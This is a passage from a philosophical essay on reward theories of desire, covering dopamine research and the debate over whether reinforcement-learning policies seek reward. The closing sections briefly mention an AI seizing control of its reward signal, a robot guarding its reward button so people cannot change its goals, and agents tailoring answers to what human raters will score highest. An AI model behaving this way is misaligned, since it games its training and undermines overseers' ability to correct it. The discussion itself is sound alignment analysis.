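They might do better to appeal to planning. A model-based learner can imagine drinking the juice and evaluate the imagined drink by the standard it would apply to a real one. The state that makes juice a reward would then be active before any juice arrived. Pober could call the result an expected reward, but it would come from the same standing state that the original theory identifies with desire. The choice between the theories would matter much less for creatures that plan this way. Schroeder would have to amend his definition, though, because it concerns representing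 the juice as actually there, and imagining juice doesn't do that.

The timing argument therefore succeeds for occurrent desires, but for standing desires it needs step 5, which Arpaly and Schroeder can reject if they accept that some desires have no effects.

### Can a prediction be a desire?

Arpaly and Schroeder considered identifying desires with predictions of reward but decided against it because, they argue, predictions can be true or false and desires can't. We might call Homer's desire for a Milky Way unwise, but it would be odd to call it false. The state they chose avoids this problem. The reward system's predictions of future reward can be wrong, but it can't be wrong about how much reward it is receiving, because the amount it registers is the amount of reward.

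Pober replies with a distinction that the philosopher Bence Nanay draws in *Mental Imagery* (2023). *Intrinsic* direction of fit concerns how a state represents the world, while *extrinsic* direction of fit concerns what we do when the state and the world disagree. In an example from Elizabeth Anscombe, a shopper carries a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Both lists might read "butter", but the men use them differently. If there is no butter in the basket, the shopper should add some and the detective should correct his notes.

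Nanay argues that desires represent their goals in a purely descriptive way. A smoker who wants to go outside for a cigarette pictures the best cigarette she has ever had and leaves out the rain, the smelly alley and her mosquito bite. On his account, this picture is mental imagery, which, like perception, represents things as being a certain way and contains no instruction to act. Pober needs only the claim that a desire's content can be true or false. Suppose he both believes and wants it to be sunny in Boston tomorrow. The belief and the desire have the same content, which will turn out true or false. If the morning is grey, he should give up the belief. To satisfy the desire, he should use a weather machine if he has one, and otherwise he'll be disappointed.

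This answers the objection that a desire can't have content that is true or false. Nanay remarks that Schroeder's theory gives no obvious reason to think desires have a special direction of fit, so Arpaly and Schroeder need to defend that assumption separately.

But it's less clear that a prediction of reward has the right *extrinsic* direction of fit. When the bar disappoints Homer, his reward system lowers its prediction, just as he would correct a false belief. The contents of the desire and the prediction don't quite match either. Homer wants to eat a Milky Way, and eating one satisfies that desire even though the prediction that it would be *rewarding* turns out to be false.

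Yon's *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* describes other models that explain desires as predictions. In these models, a desire-like state is a prediction that carries more weight than the incoming evidence, so the animal has to change the world to make it come true. Evidence can change Pober's predictions, however, as Homer's disappointment shows.

Pober could accept that a desire is like a belief in this respect. People do lose desires when the thing they wanted disappoints them, and Tooming, in *Desire's Own Reasons*, holds that a desire is correct when getting its object would satisfy the person. Homer's desire would then have been real but mistaken, which seems right. Accepting this would bring the revised theory close to the evaluative view, which holds that wanting something is seeing it as good in some way.

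### Addiction and blame

Arpaly and Schroeder think that how much we should blame someone depends on which intrinsic desires her action reveals and how strong they are. They compare two parents who leave their small children in a freezing car overnight, one to take cocaine and the other to watch a football match. Both have done something terrible, but most people judge the addict a little less harshly.

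To see how the theory might explain this, suppose both parents are moved with a strength of 10. The match really is worth 10 to the football fan. The cocaine is worth only 3 to the addict when she takes it, but addiction makes her reward system predict 10. On the original theory, her desire for cocaine has a strength of 3, and the other 7 points of her motivation come from a faulty prediction. She therefore cares more about her children, relative to the drug, than her behaviour suggests.

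On the revised theory, the prediction is itself the desire. The addict wants cocaine with a strength of 10, just as the fan wants to watch the match, so this argument no longer excuses the addict. Pober doesn't conclude that addicts are fully to blame, and he expects that there are other grounds for excusing them. He also admits that he is translating the brain evidence on craving into terms that the scientists who collected it don't use.

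The addict's prediction would normally fall towards 3 after enough disappointments. On Schroeder's view, as Noggle (2016) explains it in *Addiction, Compulsion, and Persistent Temptation*, the prediction stays high because the drug triggers dopamine release directly and bypasses the mechanism that usually limits such learning. Schroeder defines desire by what a properly working reward system treats as a reward, so he concludes that addicts, insofar as their addictions move them, "are moved by forces other than desires".

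A revised reward theorist could add the same condition, counting only the predictions of a properly working system as desires. The extra 7 would again not be part of what the addict wants, and the addict would again have an excuse. So the disagreement about blame depends less on whether desire is tied to received or expected reward than on whether a motive produced by a malfunction can be a desire. Holton and Berridge (2014), in *Addiction between compulsion and choice*, think it can, and describe a *desire* for the drug that "takes on a life of its own". *The Science and Moral Psychology of Addiction* instead introduces a separate kind of state, the "hybrid intention", which is closely tied to action but not directly controlled by the will.

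In his review of *In Praise of Desire*, Holton also criticises the excuse. He thinks a craving is just what a strong unsatisfied desire is like, so the addict's cravings are evidence that her desire is strong. Arpaly and Schroeder also claim that addicts act partly from habit. Holton replies that people can often stop a tic once they notice it, whereas noticing an addiction does little to weaken it. He adds that cruelty is no more excusable for being habitual. He suggests instead that the addict's desire is strong enough to overwhelm her self-control, whereas the football fan's desire can't have been that strong, so the fan must have lacked self-control. Pober could accept this explanation, since it allows the addict's desire to be as strong as it looks.

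But addicts can often resist. Noggle discusses studies in which 80 to 90 per cent of addicted pilots and doctors abstained when they faced drug tests and would lose their jobs if they failed. He focuses on the 10 to 20 per cent who did not, and suggests that their motivation is unusually persistent. Normally an urge disappears when we see that acting on it would be disastrous or disgusting. Someone who learns that there are rat droppings in the doughnuts needs no willpower to refuse them. If an addict's urge stays despite what she knows, she has to keep resisting it, and resistance gets harder the longer it goes on. That could partly excuse her for giving in, even if she wants the drug as much as the revised theory implies.

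## Does the brain's dopamine system work as the theory requires?

Lauria and Deonna call it one of the field's dogmas that the brain's reward system is the key to understanding desire. Schroeder develops this idea into a specific model. As a reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes it, dopamine cells in the midbrain receive signals from representations of things in the world, which involve the orbitofrontal cortex behind the forehead, and from representations of the body's needs, in the hypothalamus. The cells then broadcast a reward signal to much of the brain. In the striatum, a large structure below the cortex, this signal helps select the animal's current action and forms its habits over time. In this model, the representations are intrinsic desires because they can drive the reward signal.

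The dopamine system supports the theory only if it both drives learning and moves the animal towards what it wants. Pober's revised theory also requires the system to predict reward.

### From the juice to the light

The best-known evidence comes from the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz, who records the activity of single cells in monkeys. Pober describes an experiment in which monkeys get apple juice for pressing the correct one of two levers when a light comes on. At first their dopamine system responds to the juice, and later to the light instead. Pober cites *Neuronal activity in monkey ventral striatum related to the expectation of reward* (Schultz, Apicella and colleagues, 1992), but that paper reports on 420 neurons in the striatum, which receives dopamine signals, and not on the dopamine neurons themselves. His description better fits an experiment in *Responses of Monkey Dopamine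 Neurons to Reward and Conditioned Stimuli* (Schultz, Apicella and Ljungberg, 1993).

In the 1993 experiment, two macaques each kept one hand on a resting key. An instruction light showed which of two levers to press, and a trigger light showed when to reach for it. Half a second after a correct press, the monkey received a drop of apple juice. The monkeys learned three versions of this task, and in the last one they had to remember the correct lever for a couple of seconds after the instruction light went out. The researchers recorded from 76 dopamine neurons while the monkeys were learning and from 163 once they performed reliably.

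| Event | Neurons responding during learning | Neurons responding after learning |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction light | 56% | 44% |
| Trigger light | 36% | 40% |
| Juice | 25% | 9% |

The response to juice faded, as the prediction-error equation implies it should. The response to the lights did not grow to replace it, probably because the monkeys had already learned a simpler task with a trigger light. Schultz and colleagues summarise that earlier training, in which the response transferred fully from the reward to the light. The neurons responded to the reward while the monkeys were learning and to the light once they had mastered the task. After much more practice, the response to the light became much weaker too.

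Hollerman and Schultz (1998), in *Dopamine neurons report an error in the temporal prediction of reward*, gave trained monkeys their juice half a second late. Activity in their dopamine neurons dipped when the juice usually came and rose when it actually arrived. We would expect this if the neurons compare the juice with a prediction of when it will come, but it is hard to explain if they respond simply to juice.

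These results support the claim that the brain has roughly the right kind of reward-learning system. But a prediction error depends on both received and expected reward, so the recordings don't directly measure either of the quantities that the two theories identify with desire. Since the cells barely respond to juice that a monkey fully expects and still wants, whatever makes juice a reward must lie upstream of them, as it does in Schroeder's model.

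The same point applies to the strength of desire. Schultz (2024), in *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization*, notes that as an animal's predictions rise, only a better reward excites the dopamine cells as much as before. The size of this response therefore can't measure how strongly a monkey wants its usual juice. Schroeder instead measures this by the juice's own contribution to the response, so nobody can read the strength of a desire off a recording of dopamine cells.

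Pober faces a different problem, which is that none of the dopamine neurons in the 1993 experiment stayed active while the monkeys waited between the two lights. Schultz and colleagues inferred that these cells do not encode the expectation of reward. A burst lasting a fraction of a second can hardly be all there is to a desire that keeps a monkey waiting for several seconds. Neurons in the striatum and frontal cortex stay active through such delays, so the 1992 paper on the striatum may suggest a better location for Pober's predictive states than the dopamine recordings do. He could accept this, since he declines to say which cells realise the states in his theory until neuroscientists agree about what dopamine does.

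### A signal without a reward object

In 1954 the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into rats' brains and let the rats press a lever to switch on the current. When the electrode was in the septal area, towards the front of the brain, rats pressed the lever hundreds of times an hour. They soon stopped pressing it when Olds and Milner turned off the current. The lever brought no food, water or anything else that normally rewards a rat.

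Nobody yet knew that dopamine carried signals between nerve cells, and the current must have excited many other cells. Researchers can now use light to stimulate dopamine neurons selectively. Schultz's 2024 paper reports that monkeys and rodents repeat behaviour that excites these neurons, which is good evidence that the signal can drive learning without a reward object.

It is less clear what such a rat wants. The electrode, like an addictive drug, produces the learning signal directly, without the representation that Schroeder's definition requires, so the lever-pressing alone doesn't show that the rat has an intrinsic desire. Yet the rat seems to want something very much, since it hurries to the lever and presses it for hours.

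Pober can explain the hurry more easily. The rat's reward system has learned to predict reward when the lever is in view, and this prediction moves the rat. But Pober also needs to say what the rat predicts will be rewarding, since the lever is only a cue. If the current produces a sensation the rat can represent, the rat may want that sensation. If it produces none, the prediction of reward has no object, and Pober's definition doesn't clearly apply.

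Perhaps the rat wants nothing, and the current has only reinforced the movement of pressing. *Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates*, a review, mentions that rats also run through mazes for stimulation, so the effect isn't confined to one movement. But a rat could also learn a maze route by having each turn reinforced. To show that the rat wanted the stimulation itself, an experimenter would need to show that it took a new route as soon as it had reason to think the route led to the current.

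### Wanting without learning

The psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson argue that the word "reward" covers three different things, which they call liking, "wanting" and learning. Liking is the pleasure an animal takes in a reward. "Wanting" is *incentive salience*, which makes a cue or reward catch the animal's attention and draw the animal towards it. "Wanting" need not be conscious or match what a person thinks is worth having. They hold that dopamine is needed for "wanting" but not for liking or for at least some kinds of learning.

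*What is the role of dopamine in reward* (1998) reports experiments that destroyed up to 99 per cent of the dopamine in parts of rats' brains. Such rats don't feed themselves. But when the experimenters put sugar solution in their mouths, the rats made the same facial movements as normal rats, which lick at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. The rats without dopamine could also learn to dislike a sweet taste that had been followed by illness. Since they still reacted normally to sweetness, loss of pleasure can't easily explain why they stopped eating.

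Siobhan Robinson, Richard Palmiter and colleagues separated wanting from learning more directly in *Distinguishing whether dopamine regulates liking, wanting, and/or learning about rewards* (2005). They used mice genetically altered so that they cannot make dopamine. These mice hardly move, and they starve unless they get L-dopa, a drug that the brain converts into dopamine. The researchers gave some of them caffeine instead, which made them active enough to explore a T-shaped maze with food in one arm. Without dopamine, the mice did not seek the food as normal mice do. But when they later received L-dopa, their behaviour showed that they had already learned where the food was. The researchers concluded that mice need dopamine to seek rewards but not to like them or learn about them.

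The mice needed L-dopa regularly to stay alive, so dopamine might have strengthened their memories some time after each training session. That would not help the reward theory much, because in the kind of learning it describes, the dopamine signal has to come soon after the behaviour it strengthens. These mice had no such signal when they found the food.

If Robinson and colleagues are right, Schroeder can respond in two ways. The first is to keep the link between desire and learning but give up the claim that dopamine underlies it. Desire would then be a state of whatever system these mice used to learn where the food was. His definition could stay the same, since it refers to a learning signal and not to any particular chemical. But his argument from a common cause would fail, because the system these mice used to learn did not motivate them to act.

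The other response is to keep the claim that desire is a state of the dopamine system but stop defining desire by its role in learning. The state would count as desire because the dopamine system gets animals to pursue things, and its role in learning would be a further effect. This fits the evidence from the mice well, but it is no longer a reward theory in Schroeder's sense and is closer to the action theory that he rejected.

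A later experiment, reported in Robinson and Berridge's *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (2013), may seem even worse for him. Rats learned that the appearance of a particular lever meant a squirt of intensely salty water into their mouths, and they began to shrink from the lever. The experimenters then injected drugs that made the rats' bodies crave salt, a state they had never been in before. When the lever next appeared, the rats went up to it and nibbled it before they had tasted salt in this new state, so no rewarding experience had taught them to approach it.

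But Schroeder's definition requires only that getting the salt *would* drive learning, and it very probably would have as soon as these rats tasted it. So the rats show at most that an animal can want something without prior reward learning. A counterexample would be an animal that wanted salt even though getting it could never drive learning, like Sinhababu's imaginary Unconditionable.

Pober's theory does worse if the reward system's predictions are just averages of past experience, because all the rats' experience of the salt had been bad. He would have to say that the system can revise a prediction as soon as the body's state changes. That is reasonable, but it requires more than the simple value estimates in the juice example.

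In *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals* (2015), Schultz calls incentive salience "at odds with current results" on dopamine's role in learning. He traces it to an earlier view that dopamine serves attention, which researchers held before they distinguished the successive parts of the dopamine response. His own 1993 paper suggested that dopamine neurons take part in basic attentional and motivational processes. But the evidence that dopamine *can* drive learning is compatible with the mouse results, which suggest that some reward learning can happen without dopamine.

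Schultz defines reward by more than learning. He lists three functions of reward (learning, approach and decision-making, and positive emotion) and counts as a reward anything with the potential to make us approach and consume it. He also says that desire requires a prediction, or at least a representation, of reward. This fits Pober's view better than it fits the original theory.

### Does dopamine signal prediction errors at all?

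In *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) call the prediction-error account one of the most influential ideas in neuroscience, "although not without controversy". Part of the controversy is about how many things dopamine signals. The Notre Dame reviewer points out that dopamine neurons respond to novelty and uncertainty as well as reward. About 14 per cent of midbrain dopamine neurons fire in response to unpleasant events such as pain, at least when the animal seems to have some chance of controlling them.

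*Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond* (Diederen and Fletcher, 2020) describes theories on which dopamine codes *unsigned* prediction errors, which measure how surprising an event is but not whether it is better or worse than expected. A theory of desire needs the sign, because otherwise an equally surprising electric shock and drop of juice would produce the same signal, and the theory could not tell what an animal wants from what it dreads. Reward theorists could restrict their claim to the dopamine neurons that distinguish good from bad, but they would then be identifying desire with a state of only part of the dopamine system.

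Dopamine can also help animals learn about things that are not rewards. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* (Nasser, Calu and colleagues, 2017) reviews evidence that prediction errors do much more than transfer value from a reward to its cue. In one experiment (Sharpe and colleagues, 2017), experimenters presented rats with pairs of neutral cues and no reward, under conditions in which rats would not normally learn that one cue followed the other. The rats did learn this if the experimenters briefly stimulated their dopamine neurons when the second cue began. If that cue later came to predict food, the rats looked for food after the first cue too. A reward theorist shouldn't conclude that the second cue was already a reward during the original pairing, so the theory needs some way to distinguish reward learning from other learning that dopamine supports.

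Greenstreet and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, found something similar in mice choosing between actions based on sounds. Dopamine in the rear part of the striatum signalled how unexpected the mouse's own movement was, regardless of the movement's value. This signal strengthened whatever the mouse repeatedly did after a given sound. It could not support reward-guided learning by itself, but it helped stabilize associations that the ordinary reward signal had established. This result partly helps Schroeder, who has always held that habits are not desires, because it suggests that the brain may train the two with different signals. But both signals use dopamine, so he can no longer identify the reward system by its chemistry.

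Jeong and colleagues object to the whole prediction-error account in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (2022). They propose that an animal looks back from an important event, such as a reward, and works out what tends to come before it, rather than looking forward from a cue and correcting its predictions. On their account, dopamine marks an event as one whose causes are worth learning.

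In one simple test, Jeong and colleagues gave mice drops of sugar water at random times, with no cue. If dopamine signals prediction errors, their dopamine response to the sugar should stay level or shrink as they get used to receiving it in that setting. If the looking-back account is right, the response should grow, and it did. Pober cites this paper as casting doubt on the brain areas Schroeder chose, and adds that "the error prediction model is still safe". But Jeong and colleagues concluded that dopamine conveys causal associations, not reward prediction errors.

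Qian and colleagues defend the prediction-error account in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (2025). Their mice learned that an odour predicted water. When the mice began to get extra water between trials, the odour became less informative about when water would come, and both their licking and their dopamine response to it decreased. Neither decreased if a different odour preceded the extra water. The looking-back model could not explain this pattern, but a temporal-difference model could if it represented the time between trials in a suitable way.

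That proviso weakens the defence a little, because a model that can change its representation of the situation has more room to fit the data. Still, the experiment also raises a problem for Jeong and colleagues' model, and the question remains open. The answer matters little to the original reward theory. Schroeder leaves what exactly reward is to the mathematical theories of learning, which are still developing, and he could agree that a reward is whatever prompts an animal to look for causes. The answer matters more to Pober. If Jeong and colleagues are right, the animal would still predict rewards, but it would work the predictions out from what it had learned about causes, and a burst of dopamine at the light would no longer be good evidence that a prediction had just risen.

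Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023), in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, propose that dopamine contributes to learning by setting how fast an animal adjusts its policy, not by serving as the error. They tracked the face and body movements of untrained mice as the mice learned that a cue came shortly before a reward. The strength of a mouse's dopamine response to the first rewards was related to how its behaviour developed, but not to how its brain came to register the cue's value. They also stimulated or suppressed dopamine by amounts that matched natural responses. The results fitted their model.

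On this account juice still affects learning, so one might say that the mouse's brain constitutes juice as a reward. But a large dopamine response would mean that the mouse was learning quickly, not necessarily that it wanted the juice very much. To measure desire by learning, Schroeder would therefore have to separate how much an event is worth from how much the animal should learn from it at that moment.

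### From value signals to desire

Even if neuroscientists agreed about dopamine, someone would still have to show that the signals they had found were desires. Hartner (2014), in *From desire to subjective value*, doubts that anyone can. He discusses neuroeconomics, which combines economic models of choice with brain recordings. Its central concept is *subjective value*, defined as the average firing rate of certain groups of neurons that imperfectly predict what an animal will choose.

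Researchers first work out values from behaviour. Suppose a monkey prefers one slice of apple to three raisins, prefers six raisins to the slice, and has no preference between the slice and four raisins. The slice is then worth about four raisins to it. Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad used this method with different juices and recorded from 931 cells in the orbitofrontal cortex. Some cells tracked the value of a juice on offer, some tracked the value of the juice the monkey chose, and others responded to the type of juice chosen. In further recordings from 557 cells, the response to a juice's value was largely the same whichever juice was offered as the alternative.

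Schroeder's model also gives the orbitofrontal cortex a part in desire, but Hartner argues that we explain very little by saying that these cells show how much the monkey wants each juice. Every option has some subjective value, including the ones the monkey turns down, so having a desire for an option can't explain why the monkey chooses it. If we instead identify desire with utility, the economists' measure of how much an option is worth to someone, the problem is that people sometimes choose against their calculated utilities. In the Allais paradox, for example, outcomes that should make no difference change which of two gambles people pick. Hartner thinks that if we added enough exceptions to the ordinary concept of desire to predict such choices, it would no longer be the ordinary concept.

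The objection about rejected options is weaker than it looks. When we say that someone took the tea because she wanted it, we usually mean that she wanted it *more* than the coffee, which can be true even if she wanted the coffee too. The Allais paradox is a problem for anyone who defines desire by choice, but Schroeder defines it by learning, so he can allow that people don't always do what they most want.

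Hartner's point about where the concepts come from is stronger. Neuroeconomists took the concept of utility from economics, where it describes observed choices, and then looked for neurons to match it, not for desires. Hartner concludes only that desires play no part in this science's explanations, not that there are none. Natural kindists therefore can't assume that a signal is a desire just because it is real and helps to explain behaviour. They have to show that it does enough of what we ordinarily expect of a desire, and that no other signal does it better.

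On that test, subjective value plausibly guides choice. In the research Hartner describes, dopamine neurons help the animal learn these values, and cells elsewhere use them to select a movement. A monkey could then keep choosing a juice because of its learned value after the juice had stopped rewarding it, just as Homer bought his Milky Way. The value signal would be the closest thing in the monkey's brain to a desire in Pober's sense, but Schroeder's theory would imply that the monkey no longer wanted the juice it was choosing.

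## What does a reward signal do to the policy it trains?

Neuroscientists have to use recordings and lesions to infer what the brain's reward signal does. In an artificial learner, the rule by which reward changes the policy is known because a programmer wrote it. Several AI researchers think this rule already shows that a trained policy need not want reward. The simplest version of the rule, which is one line long, supports part of their claim.

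### One parameter and two levers

Suppose a program can press a left lever or a right lever, and a single adjustable number, θ (theta), determines how likely it is to press each. The probability of pressing left is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

which is 0.5 when θ is 0 and approaches 1 as θ grows. The rest of the time the program presses right. A modern policy is usually a neural network with millions or billions of these numbers, called *parameters*, but the same rule can adjust all of them.

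The designer wants a high expected reward, which is the reward from each lever weighted by the probability of pressing it. If π(a) is the probability of action a and r(a) is its reward, then

expected reward = π(left) r(left) + π(right) r(right)

To decide which way to move θ, we need to know how fast this total changes as θ changes. The rewards themselves don't depend on θ, so only the probabilities matter:

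slope = r(left) ∂π(left)/∂θ + r(right) ∂π(right)/∂θ

The learner can't calculate this directly, because it doesn't know what the other lever would have paid. But ∂π/∂θ equals π × ∂log π/∂θ, and substituting this turns the slope into an average over the actions that the policy itself takes:

slope = average of r(a) × ∂log π(a)/∂θ

The learner can therefore press one lever, see what it pays, and take a step based on that single sample:

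θ ← θ + α × r × ∂log π(a)/∂θ

Here α (alpha) is the step size. This update rule is the simplest of a family of rules called REINFORCE. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) showed that these rules adjust a network along the gradient of expected reward, the direction in which expected reward rises fastest. Researchers call such methods *policy-gradient* methods. In a task with many steps, the return replaces r.

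The derivative ∂log π/∂θ is 1 − p for a left press and −p for a right press. Suppose θ starts at 0, the step size is 1, and the program presses left three times, getting a reward of 1 each time.

| Press | Probability of left beforehand | Change in θ | Probability of left afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | +0.50 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.62 | +0.38 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.71 | +0.29 | 0.76 |

If pressing the right lever gives a reward of 0, this program learns nothing from pressing it, because the update to θ is multiplied by the reward. In *Policy Gradient*, a university lecture, Grosse and Ba compare REINFORCE with supervised training for a network that names the digit in an image. Each supervised update pushes the network towards the correct digit, whereas a REINFORCE update, with a reward of 1 for a correct guess, can only push it towards the digit it guessed.

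Programmers usually subtract a *baseline* from the reward before multiplying. With a baseline of 0.5, a first press of the left lever raises θ by 0.25 instead of 0.5, but a first press of the unrewarded right lever now also raises it by 0.25, so the program learns from unrewarded presses too. The average step stays the same. Williams observed, according to Kaelbling's survey of the field, that the choice of baseline can greatly affect how quickly learning converges. If the baseline is a critic's value estimate, the multiplier in the update for a one-step task like this is the reward prediction error.

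### Where the number goes

In these examples, the reward is used only in the update. The digit network takes in an image and outputs a guess, then the training process calculates the reward and changes the network. The lever program has no input at all. *Utility ≠ Reward*, a 2019 essay by Mikulik, states the general point that the policy makes each decision independently of the reward signal, and that training standardly uses the signal only to change the policy between decisions.

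Ringer (2022), in *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, contrasts this with training a dog by giving it biscuits. The dog likes biscuits and learns that sitting brings them. Ringer thinks reinforcement learning is more like telling a hundred dogs to sit, breeding from the ones that do and killing the rest. Eventually this produces a dog that sits on command, though no dog has ever had a biscuit. If we imagine the policy as a conscious creature, it wakes with no memories, acts for a while and loses consciousness. When it wakes again, it is slightly more inclined to do some things than before.

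The practical difference appears when the rewards change. In a reply to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the essayist Gwern describes a simple network without inputs that learns by REINFORCE to choose the left of two options. Training stops, and then the experimenter swaps the rewards. The network goes on choosing left because it receives no information about the swap. Even if training resumes, it may take a long time to change. A policy that chooses left 99 per cent of the time will try right only about once in a hundred choices, and under plain REINFORCE the unrewarded left choices don't change the policy. Gwern's wider point is that this depends on the set-up, because a network that receives its past rewards as an input can learn to switch without further training.

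Mikulik and Ringer both take the argument too far. Mikulik claims that one can't pursue something one has no direct access to, so the reward function can't be the policy's objective. Ringer thinks it should be obvious that a model won't learn the goal of getting more reward, since it never observes the reward. But people often pursue things they never observe. A man can work for years to be remembered after his death. He needs a way to represent being remembered and some beliefs about how to bring it about. A policy that could represent the reward signal might likewise pursue it without ever receiving it as an input. The update rule shows that a policy can do well in training without representing its reward, but it doesn't rule out that some policies will come to represent it.

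The rule also doesn't apply to the reward object. A robot may see the can it is supposed to pick up through its camera, even though its policy never receives the reward signal that follows. So a policy could respond to the object, and perhaps even want it, without access to the signal.

### Turner's argument

Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) makes the best-known case against assuming that trained agents seek reward. Turner calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it gets a lot of reward and, when it must choose between getting reward and having the task done, reliably chooses reward. Because this definition is in terms of choices, an agent could satisfy it without explicitly representing reward.

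Turner predicts that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with neural networks) will not come to value their reward signal intrinsically and above all else. He also thinks it is a mistake to treat a reward function as a utility function, which scores how good each outcome is, and writes that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent".

Turner illustrates the prediction with the example of someone eating pizza with friends after work. The taste triggers a reward signal in her brain, and *credit assignment*, the process that determines what to strengthen, identifies the thoughts and decisions that led to the reward. These might include the thought that it will be fun to see friends, the knowledge that the pizza shop is nearby, and the routine for taking out a wallet. All of them become more likely to be activated in similar situations. None of them is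 about reward, so eating this pizza does little to make her seek reward. If she had instead been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, that thought would have helped cause the reward, and credit assignment would have strengthened the thought. If this happened often enough, she could come to care about reward for its own sake.

REINFORCE changes each parameter according to how that parameter affected the probability of the action taken, without singling out thoughts. Turner originally wrote that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. He corrected this a few months later, because policy-gradient updates don't always work that way, and wrote instead that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. This is more accurate, but it weakens the pizza example a little, since an update could build a new link between a prediction of reward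 and an action even if no such link had been active. Turner accepts that this is possible but thinks it is only one of many ways an agent might develop.

In his other example, a person trains a robot to put rubbish in a bin. Whenever the robot succeeds, the person presses a button that sends a reward signal. Turner calls this signal a "cognition-updater" to avoid the associations of the word "reward". While the robot works, its network is presumably processing the rubbish and the bin, so training strengthens routines that deal with rubbish and bins. Later the robot learns what the button does. It could press the button itself, but Turner asks why it would. Pressing would make it more inclined to press again, and nothing in its training has made it care about that.

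A robot might press its reward button, or at least guard it, for reasons other than wanting reward. Turner's collaborator Quintin Pope points out that it might want control of the button to stop people from changing its goals.

The robot could also simply acquire the habit by bumping the button early in training. The update would make that press more likely, as it would any other rewarded action, just as the first press of the left lever raised its probability from 0.50 to 0.62. Turner's answer is to keep the button out of reach until the robot can foresee what pressing it would do. He thereby concedes that whether a policy becomes a reward optimizer depends on what happens to it in training. And since his definition requires only the right choices, a robot with merely a strong button-pressing habit might count as a reward optimizer while wanting reward no more than Quinn's man wants his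 radios on.

Turner admits that people may not fit his view. In a footnote he guesses that most people, unless they were very hungry, would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. If pleasure were the brain's reward signal, that choice would make them reward optimizers by definition. He doubts that pleasure is the reward signal, and Schroeder's reply to Morillo gives his doubt some support. Still, he expects intelligent agents trained by reinforcement to have some weaker, secondary interest in reward.

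In 2023 Turner added that the essay addresses only model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used method that limits how far each update can change the policy. Learners that plan ahead raise separate questions. The essay says that AIXI, a theoretical agent defined as a reward maximizer, would seize control of its reward.

### Is reward a grade?

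The lever program lends some support to Turner's claim that a reward isn't a measure of goodness. Suppose the left lever gives a reward of 11 and the right gives 10, so left is still better by 1. Without a baseline, a first press of the right lever lowers θ by 5, and the probability of pressing left falls from 0.5 to less than 0.01. The program now almost always presses the worse lever because that is the one it tried. The average step over both possible first presses still favours left, but any single reward determines how far θ moves and in which direction.

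Designers sometimes rely on this when they use *reward shaping*, giving extra reward for intermediate steps that they don't value in themselves, such as approaching the bin. Turner cites the practice as the clearest exception to the view that rewards express what someone ultimately prefers.

His original wording, that reward "does not express relative goodness", is still too strong. With a baseline of 10, the two levers again have effective rewards of 1 and 0, so the problem with the first press goes away. A reward function can drive updates and still express its designer's preferences, as it does in the cases that Bowling and colleagues' theorem covers.

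### The algorithm's target and the policy's target

Turner's essay criticizes textbooks for describing reinforcement learning as maximizing reward. In the discussion below it, Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected that the title implies there is only one optimization target. He distinguishes what the learning algorithm optimizes from what the trained policy optimizes, and avoids talking about what the "agent" optimizes because that could mean either. REINFORCE clearly optimizes reward, in the sense that its updates tend to increase it. A textbook can therefore correctly describe the algorithm as optimizing reward, regardless of what the trained policy optimizes.

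Mikulik had drawn much the same distinction between what a system is optimized *for* and what it is optimizing. Manufacturers have optimized bottle caps to keep bottles shut, but the caps don't pursue anything. Evolution optimized humans for replication, and we do pursue things, but rarely replication itself. If we usually did, Mikulik remarks, far more people would donate sperm and eggs. So knowing what a process selected for doesn't tell us whether the product has goals or what they are. *Two notions of a goal* (2025) similarly distinguishes *target states*, which a learned policy leads the agent to pursue, from the *success metric*, the output of the reward function.

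The distinction predated 2022. Chris van Merwijk, who had worked with Mikulik on the longer report behind the 2019 essay, commented that the report already contained Turner's basic point. Another commenter quoted a 2019 report by K. Eric Drexler that describes rewards as signals that guide training, not "sources of value to agents". Turner replied that researchers who accepted the point in principle often forgot it when they reasoned about particular training runs.

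Turner later gave an example. By his account, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio presented workshop slides implying that reinforcement learning produces agents that maximize reward, and was incredulous when Turner disagreed. One reader suggested that they had been talking about different things, Bengio about what training searches for and Turner about what the policy ends up pursuing. Turner thought Bengio had meant how the policies would behave outside training. If so, Ngo's distinction doesn't settle the dispute, because the two men disagree about what the policy ends up pursuing.

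### Does selection favour reward seekers?

We can't simply infer what an agent wants from what a process selected it for. The most natural reason to expect reward-seeking policies is that training favours whatever gets the most reward, and a policy that aims at reward should get a lot of it. Turner replies that if selection for something always produced agents that want it, evolution would have produced people who want above all to pass on their genes, and it hasn't.

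The analogy blocks only the general inference, though. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that people do seem to want fit grandchildren fairly strongly, and that further selection would strengthen that desire. He also doubts that the human brain is purely a reinforcement learner. If it isn't, people are a poor guide to what reinforcement learning produces.

Turner's other answer is more precise. If an agent in training gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is always the only red object, then every update that favours getting reward equally favours reaching the goal and reaching red things. Selection can't distinguish between policies that behave identically in training. Mikulik imagines the same situation in a set of mazes whose exit doors are always red. When the policy later faces mazes with blue exits and red objects elsewhere, it might find the exit, walk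 into walls, or competently go to the red object every time, and the reward in training would have been the same in each case.

This argument assumes that reward is perfectly correlated with doing the intended task. Christiano thinks that in practice the two nearly always diverge somewhere in training. An agent that understands the world well would then earn more reward by choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded than by trying to do the task, so the updates would favour the first policy. Lukas Finnveden gives the example of an agent that learns from human ratings, which can almost always do slightly better by working out which answer the rater will score highest.

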